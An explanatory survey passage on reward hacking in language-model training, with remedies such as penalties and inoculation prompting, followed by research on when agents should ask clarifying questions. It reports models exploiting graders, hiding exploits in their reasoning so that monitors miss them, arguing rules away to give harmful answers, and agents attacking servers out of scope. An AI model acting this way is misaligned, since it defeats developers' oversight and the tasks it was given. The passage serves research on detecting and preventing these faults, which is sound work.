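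Suppose a model makes 256 attempts per training step, and telling it not to exploit the grader cuts the share of attempts that do so from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The grader then rewards about one exploit every 39 steps, or about 13 over 500 steps, instead of two or three per step. Each rewarded exploit makes the next more likely, so the ban may only delay the model in learning to exploit the grader. The ban would prevent this if the model never tried an exploit, or if its honest attempts earned as much reward.

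In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models for 500 steps on difficult programming problems with an exploitable grader. A second, stricter grader checked the programs but had no effect on the reward. Every prompt described the known exploits, and five versions framed them differently, from asking the model to use them to saying that only dangerously misaligned AIs would.

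All four models learned to exploit the grader under all five framings. The two prohibitions delayed and modestly reduced the exploits but didn't prevent them. Almost none of the programs passed the strict grader, so the models could rarely earn reward without exploiting the grader they were trained on. The result therefore applies best to tasks that a model can't yet solve. Describing the exploits in the prompt may have helped the models find them.

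The framing had a larger effect on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Another language model judged whether the reasoning before each exploit acknowledged the exploit, omitted it, or presented it as legitimate.

| Share of exploits that the reasoning hid or disguised | Prompt asked for exploits | Neutral prompt | Prompt forbade exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2% | 98% | 99% |
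| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 80% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 0% | 11% |

With the ban, the smaller Qwen model went from almost always acknowledging its exploits in its reasoning to never acknowledging them. A developer who forbids exploits while rewarding them may therefore get a model that still exploits the grader and is harder to monitor. But a ban isn't always the reason models hide exploits, since two of the models hid most of theirs under the neutral prompt, and Gemma usually acknowledged its exploits regardless of the prompt.

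After training, the smaller Qwen model still identified the same techniques as exploits in multiple-choice questions. But when Hu and colleagues asked the model about its own use of them, it often described them as a way to prevent exploits.

### A rule learned before the reward

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a rule works better if the model has learned it thoroughly in earlier training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, on a written constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They first used documents about the rules and examples of answers that followed them, then reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether the answers complied.

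The researchers then trained the resulting models and the original gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded exploits. The original model's exploit rate on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to exploit the tests. In another version, about a quarter of each training step was questions on which the model was rewarded for following the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric. Adding these questions didn't reduce the exploits.

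The rule still had some influence in other settings. On short writing tasks with a stated weakness in the grading, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, the constitution-trained models exploited the weakness about half as often as the original model did after the same coding training. But on the SWE-bench tasks, automated monitors caught fewer of their exploits.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests phrased in a particular style. The constitution-trained models learned this more slowly but ended up answering about as often as the original model. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not bring the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level.

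Like the Qwen model, these models seem to have kept the rule but learned to interpret it so that it no longer covered what they were doing. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, and every coding environment in its training was exploitable. The rule might hold up better if most of the training environments had sound graders. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards that conflict with trained rules could be one factor in recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's servers even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

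### Countdown-Code and the source of the habit

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied where the habit comes from and compared ways to prevent it. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returns both its solution and the file that tests it. The observed reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is correct and uses every number exactly once. In the basic experiment, the researchers used the true reward only for measurement. An exploit is any attempt with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

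Of eight open models trained directly on the observed reward, only two learned to exploit the test. For the other six, the researchers then tried fine-tuning before the reward training, using about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed its test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these were exploits, which o4-mini had produced without being asked to.

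After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never exploited the test. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's exploitation rate rose steeply, reaching 96% of attempts in the final evaluation, while the number of puzzles it solved honestly fell. Some models were much more resistant, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero throughout. A few bad examples can therefore be enough to start the behaviour in some models, even if a check before reinforcement learning would not reveal a problem.

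Khalifa and colleagues compared four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Exploits | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid exploits in the prompt | A description of the loophole | Below 20% | Fell to zero with the stricter wording, about 40% with the milder one |
| Permit exploits in the training prompt, then remove the permission | A description of the loophole | Near 100% in training, almost none afterwards | Fell early in training, then partly recovered |
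| Reduce the reward for exploits | A detector that runs throughout training | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Remove exploits from the fine-tuning examples | One check of the examples for correctness | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

The bans suppressed exploits here, unlike in the study by Hu and colleagues. One likely reason is that the model could find real solutions to these puzzles, so honest attempts could earn reward too. But under the stricter ban the model solved nothing, so a low exploit rate is not enough to show that a remedy works. Khalifa and colleagues don't explain why the model solved nothing.

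The penalties worked even though exploits still earned some reward. With a penalty of p, an honest solution earned 1, an exploit 1 − p and a failed attempt 0. If the model solves a share q of the puzzles, honest attempts earn q on average, so they earn more than exploits only if q is greater than 1 − p. For honest attempts to earn more, the model has to solve more than 75% of the puzzles with a penalty of 0.25, but only more than 25% with a penalty of 0.75. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better. On harder puzzles, exploits could still earn more even with the largest penalty tested.

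The detector was easy to build because every exploit in Countdown-Code alters the test, the puzzle's given numbers, or its target, and comparing the files with the originals reveals the change. In larger projects, where agents have legitimate reasons to edit many files, developers may have no such simple check.

### Effects on later behaviour

A model that learns to exploit one grader may do the same elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown-Code, then gave it ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, 38% exploited those tests, up from 3% before any of this training. The techniques differed from the one it had learned on the puzzles, so it had apparently picked up a general tendency. When training included the reward penalty, the share was 15%.

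It is less clear whether the effects extend beyond graders. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Khalifa and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Claude models that had learned to exploit coding tests went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found no broad misalignment after models exploited real coding tasks, but they did find more deception and sabotage of oversight.

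Khursheed and colleagues found smaller effects. After the coding training, their models took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated agent tasks, and extreme misalignment stayed near zero. One constitution-trained model lied more often, but ordinary bug-fixing training also increased lying, so the exploits may not have been the cause. The three experiments used different models and training, and no single figure measures how much harm a faulty grader does later.

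### Permitting exploits during training

Inoculation prompting, the second remedy in the Countdown-Code comparison, keeps the reward and changes the instruction to match it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for supervised fine-tuning on flawed examples. If some example programs work only on the tests provided, the training prompt explicitly asks for such programs. The developer removes this request when deploying the model.

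The red-box robot shows why this might help. Suppose a designer trains it with a faulty scanner that rewards blue boxes, and every training instruction says "deliver red boxes". The robot learns to deliver blue boxes when told to deliver red ones, and may do the same in a warehouse where the scanner works. If the training instruction is instead "deliver whatever the scanner rewards", the robot can learn to deliver blue boxes without learning to disobey. This training doesn't teach it what to do when someone later asks for red boxes, so the designer relies on what the robot learned before. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which inoculation ties the unwanted behaviour to prompts the model won't normally see in use.

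Wichers and colleagues found that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without substantially reducing the skills they wanted the model to learn. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training also worked better when used in training. A plausible reason is that if the prompt alone produces the behaviour, training has little left to change in the model.

The Countdown-Code results support this for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B exploited the test in nearly every attempt while the prompt mentioned the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed that mention. Inoculation may have another benefit, since all four models Hu and colleagues studied usually acknowledged their exploits when prompted to produce them. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the exploits stopped without that prompt. Inoculation also doesn't require a detector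 or access to the true reward, so developers can use it when the other remedies aren't available.

The main objection to inoculation prompting is that it may only hide the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training with this prompt reduced emergent misalignment in standard tests, but the models still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. A developer who tested only with the standard prompt would have missed this. The inoculation prompt in that experiment was extreme, and a narrower one that only permits exploiting a test might leave fewer triggers for misalignment.

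Ordinary users could also write something close to the training prompt. One prompt in the study by Hu and colleagues told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script, and a hurried programmer might easily ask for the same thing. A model trained to exploit tests when given that instruction could then do so for someone who only wanted working code.

The permission may need to be in the training prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether a model could learn the same attitude earlier, from synthetic documents that presented exploits as acceptable. According to Khursheed and colleagues, this did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model learned to exploit its grader.

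Inoculation also gives a model little practice at solving puzzles honestly when the model uses the loophole in nearly every attempt. This may be why Qwen2.5-7B ended with fewer honest solutions than it did with penalties or clean examples. Penalties are therefore the better choice when a developer can detect the exploits, as are clean examples when the developer can remove the exploits from them. Inoculation is more useful against a fault that the developer suspects but can't detect reliably, provided they also test the model under prompts that resemble the permission.

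## When to ask which task is meant

If a robot can't tell whether the manager or the scanner is wrong, it can often ask the manager. But questions take up his time, so the robot needs a way to decide when an answer is worth that time.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the reward an agent expects if it hears the answer before it acts, minus the reward it expects if it acts now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace this measure to decision theory of the 1960s and apply it to language-model agents. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to task θ, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if that is the task. Acting now is worth

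V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a).

If question q gets answer y with probability p(y), and the answer would change the agent's beliefs to b_y, the question is worth

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent asks if this exceeds the cost of asking. An answer that couldn't change the agent's choice is worth nothing.

Suppose the warehouse robot has ten deliveries left and must choose one colour for all of them. Each box of the right colour scores 1, and each box of the wrong colour scores 0. After one unrewarded red box, the robot is 69% sure the task is red, so choosing red would give it 6.9 correct deliveries on average. With a reliable answer it would get all ten right, so the answer is worth 3.1 deliveries.

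| Unrewarded red boxes in a row | Value of an answer if the robot trusts the scanner | Value if the scanner has a 5% chance of a lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 3.1 |
| Without limit | 0 | 3.1 |

An answer is worth most after two failures, when the robot is least sure of the colour. If it assumes the scanner works, five failures make blue almost certain. But if the scanner may be faulty, the probability of red never falls below 0.31, so an answer stays worth at least 3.1 deliveries however many more failures follow.

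Many systems instead ask whenever the agent's confidence is below a fixed threshold, which doesn't account for how much the answer is worth. With a threshold of 90%, a robot that was 69% sure would ask both with one delivery left and with 1,000 left, although the answer would be worth 0.3 deliveries in the first case and 308 in the second. Dong and colleagues compared fixed thresholds with the value-of-information rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. That rule needed no tuning and did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost.

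Asking is also less valuable if the user can easily correct a mistake. If the manager inspects the first box and names the right colour when it is wrong, the robot risks only one delivery. After one failure, the expected loss is 0.31 deliveries, a tenth of the value in the table. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that accounts for such corrections when deciding whether to ask. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods in the comparison.

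### When more rewards can replace a question

The robot in the table has to commit to one colour. If it could switch colours between deliveries and the scanner was truthful, it could learn from later rewards much of what it would learn by asking. After one failure, such a robot would expect to deliver about one wrong box in the next ten, so an answer would be worth 1.0 deliveries instead of 3.1. With 1,000 deliveries left, an answer would still be worth only about 1.1, because the robot would find the right colour early.

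If the scanner may be faulty, further scans can't remove the remaining 31% chance that the manager wants red. With 1,000 deliveries left, an answer is then worth about 310 of them. Further rewards can therefore replace a question only if they are accurate. When they may not be, a question is worth more the longer the job is.

The robot could also ask someone to test the scanner. After five failures, a reliable test would be worth about 2.7 deliveries, nearly as much as the manager's answer. If the scanner works, blue is almost certain. If it is faulty, the failures aren't evidence, and the robot should go back to following the instruction. Testing the scanner helps when the manager is away or doesn't know the answer.

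### Signs that a question is needed

An agent that keeps explicit probabilities can look for a split posterior, in which two or more tasks that call for different actions are still plausible. But the posterior can stop being split just when the agent has most reason to ask. After five unrewarded red boxes, for example, a robot that trusts its scanner is 99% sure of blue, even though the conflict between the instruction and the rewards is at its strongest.

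The robot can therefore also check how probable its rewards would be if the instruction were right. If the task were red, five red boxes in a row would go unrewarded only about once in 3,000 times. This check doesn't require a list of other tasks or an estimate of the scanner's reliability. The designer only has to choose how improbable the rewards must be before the robot asks. If the robot asked whenever its first three red boxes went unrewarded, it would needlessly interrupt about 1% of the managers who wanted red.

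A language model's own confidence is harder to use, because it is often wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with a system called KnowNo. A robot might hear "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo then works as follows:

1. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
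2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The researchers set the threshold using a method called conformal prediction. They collected 400 scenarios and labelled the correct option in each. For a target success rate of 85%, they chose a threshold that the correct option reached in slightly more than 85% of those scenarios. The robot will succeed at least 85% of the time if new scenarios come from the same source, the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

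In one test of KnowNo, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it had only partly been told, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of trials and asked for help at 58% of steps. Without help, it succeeded in 38% of trials. A method that used the model's uncalibrated confidence had about the same success rate but asked at 72% of steps. In a kitchen task, GPT-3.5 replaced the original language model, and its confidence depended partly on the letter labelling each option. With these poorer confidence estimates, KnowNo still met its target for choosing the right step but asked for help in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%.

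KnowNo's guarantee counts all mistakes equally, so the threshold is the same whether the wrong choice would start a fire or put a toy in the wrong bowl. The guarantee also depends on the calibration scenarios, so it wouldn't cover a faulty scanner if none of them included one.

### How often language-model agents ask

Zhong and colleagues found that giving coding agents a way to stop and flag an error made some of them much less likely to satisfy tests that contradicted their instructions. Other researchers have studied agents that can ask a question and then continue working.

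Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, shortened 500 bug reports so that important details were missing. GPT-4o played a user who had the full report. The models being tested almost never asked questions unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required them to ask, they succeeded up to 74% more often than when they worked from the short report alone.

The researchers then made questions optional and gave each model either the short or the full report. When strongly encouraged to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to do so for 18% of the short reports and asked needlessly for 3% of the full ones. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions in nearly every case, including for 93% of the full reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. Encouraging questions in the prompt can therefore make an agent ask more often without making it better at recognising when it needs to.

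In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 300 software and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps that the agent could not resolve alone. About 42% of the gaps were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One request, for example, asked for statistics about northern California schools but named schools in southern California. A simulated colleague answered questions that targeted a gap and called all other questions irrelevant. The table shows the results for the database tasks, where success means solving a task in at least one of three attempts.

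| | Success with full information | Success when the agent had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about | Share of its questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the software tasks, no model succeeded more than 10% of the time when it had to ask. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, so one that found each of four gaps 60% of the time, independently, would find all four in 13% of attempts. The share of gaps a model asks about is therefore a better measure of how well it recognises that it needs help. No model asked about more than 62%.

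Models that recognised a problem didn't always ask about it either. In 45% of the Claude failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. More reasoning may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings, apparently because it spent the extra effort on composing its answer.

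Training seems more promising. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although each kind had only 30 test tasks.

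### Asking at the right time

An agent often has to start work before it can see what is missing from its instructions. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of the database tasks but no access to the databases, it asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61% with access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, probably because both conflicting statements were often in the description. An agent can therefore check its instructions for contradictions before it starts, but may have to look for other gaps as it works.

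An agent that asks too late gains little from the answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at fixed points during the work. On one set of tasks where the goal was unclear, agents succeeded 40% of the time without the missing information and 80% with it from the start. Their success rate was 78% when they received it a tenth of the way through, but only 50% after three-tenths and 39% after seven-tenths. Details about which data to use stayed useful for longer. The samples were small, with at most 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information.

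When the same researchers let three models decide for themselves when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. By then, most of the benefit of asking about an unclear goal was gone.

Unstated limits are a harder case. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that run a model and give it tools. Agents completed far fewer tasks when the goal was unclear. When the limits on how they could work were unclear or missing, they completed nearly as many tasks as with clear instructions, but compliance with those limits fell by 73 percentage points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would mostly help them finish incomplete work and would not prevent most of the violations.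 An agent that can finish the job may have no sign that it is missing a rule, so instructors should state limits at the start.

### What a question can cost

A question interrupts someone, and several agents may depend on the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that when an agent searches for the answer itself, that person is free to help with other tasks. The warehouse robot could read the order sheet before asking, and work on another order while it waits for a reply.

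Asking more questions doesn't always produce better results. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that success on software tasks often levels off or falls as the number of questions rises. On the cooking tasks that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of a simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked by about six percentage points. Without examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR only matched that agent, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

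The wording of a clarifying question matters too. In *LHAW* (2026), the most common fault was combining several questions into one. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models relying on prompting alone either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

A leading question can make an answer almost worthless. Suppose the robot asks after one failure, "You want blue boxes, don't you?" A manager who wants blue always agrees, but a busy manager who wants red also agrees 40% of the time. The answer is worth 0.3 deliveries, compared with 3.1 for a reliable one. The robot could instead ask, "Which colour does the customer need?" This doesn't suggest an answer, and it lets the manager name a colour the robot hasn't considered.

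The manager may not know the answer either. If he is right 90% of the time, independently of his first instruction, his answer is worth 2.1 deliveries after one failure. If he is right 69% of the time or less, it is worth nothing, because the robot is already 69% sure of red. It is also worth nothing if he reads the colour from the same order sheet again. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often wasted questions on code details the user was unlikely to know, while Claude models read the code first and asked how the program should behave.

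Most of these experiments used simulated users who had the missing information and replied at once. Real people may be slow, mistaken or annoyed, so asking them would probably improve an agent's success less.

### When nobody can answer

If the manager is away, the robot can first look for an action that is right under both readings. If "red boxes" could mean red cardboard or red labels, a red cardboard box with a red label fits both. When no such action exists, the robot can do the parts of the job it can undo or that both tasks require.

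Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a version of this in a simulated kitchen. The agent could turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but couldn't reverse any of these steps. One source of evidence favoured cake and the other toast. The best plan was to make dough, which both recipes need, and then stop.

To find such plans, their agent chooses the action with the highest value of

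Q(s, a) − λ · E_r[max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)].

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after action a, Q_r is the same quantity if r is the true reward function, and ∅ means doing nothing. The last term is a penalty equal to the reward that the action would make unattainable, averaged over the plausible reward functions, and λ sets its weight. The agent applies this penalty to single actions, not whole plans, so it can make the dough before it stops.

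After the warehouse robot carries a blue box to the dock, it can still fetch a red one instead. But if there is a 31% chance that the manager wants red, loading the blue box into the last space on the lorry has an expected loss of 0.31 deliveries.

The agent's caution depends on which reward functions it considers plausible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates agents that pursue each of the two conflicting rewards, mixes their behaviour in random proportions and infers which reward functions would explain the mixture. Following any of these inferred rewards does no worse on average than following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest because the worse original may be the faulty scanner's reward.

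The method also assumes that the right behaviour lies somewhere between what the two sources indicate. In one test, both rewards gave pasta a small value, but less than cake or toast. The main method ruled pasta out and used the flour to make dough. A variant that considered more reward functions kept the flour in case pasta was right, so it protected against more mistakes but made less progress. Even the main method occasionally did nothing when it should have made dough.

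Waiting helps only while the robot can still act on what it learns. If the lorry is about to leave with or without a box, the robot should load the colour with the higher expected value, taking into account the harm each mistake would do. It should then tell the manager what it loaded and why it was unsure.
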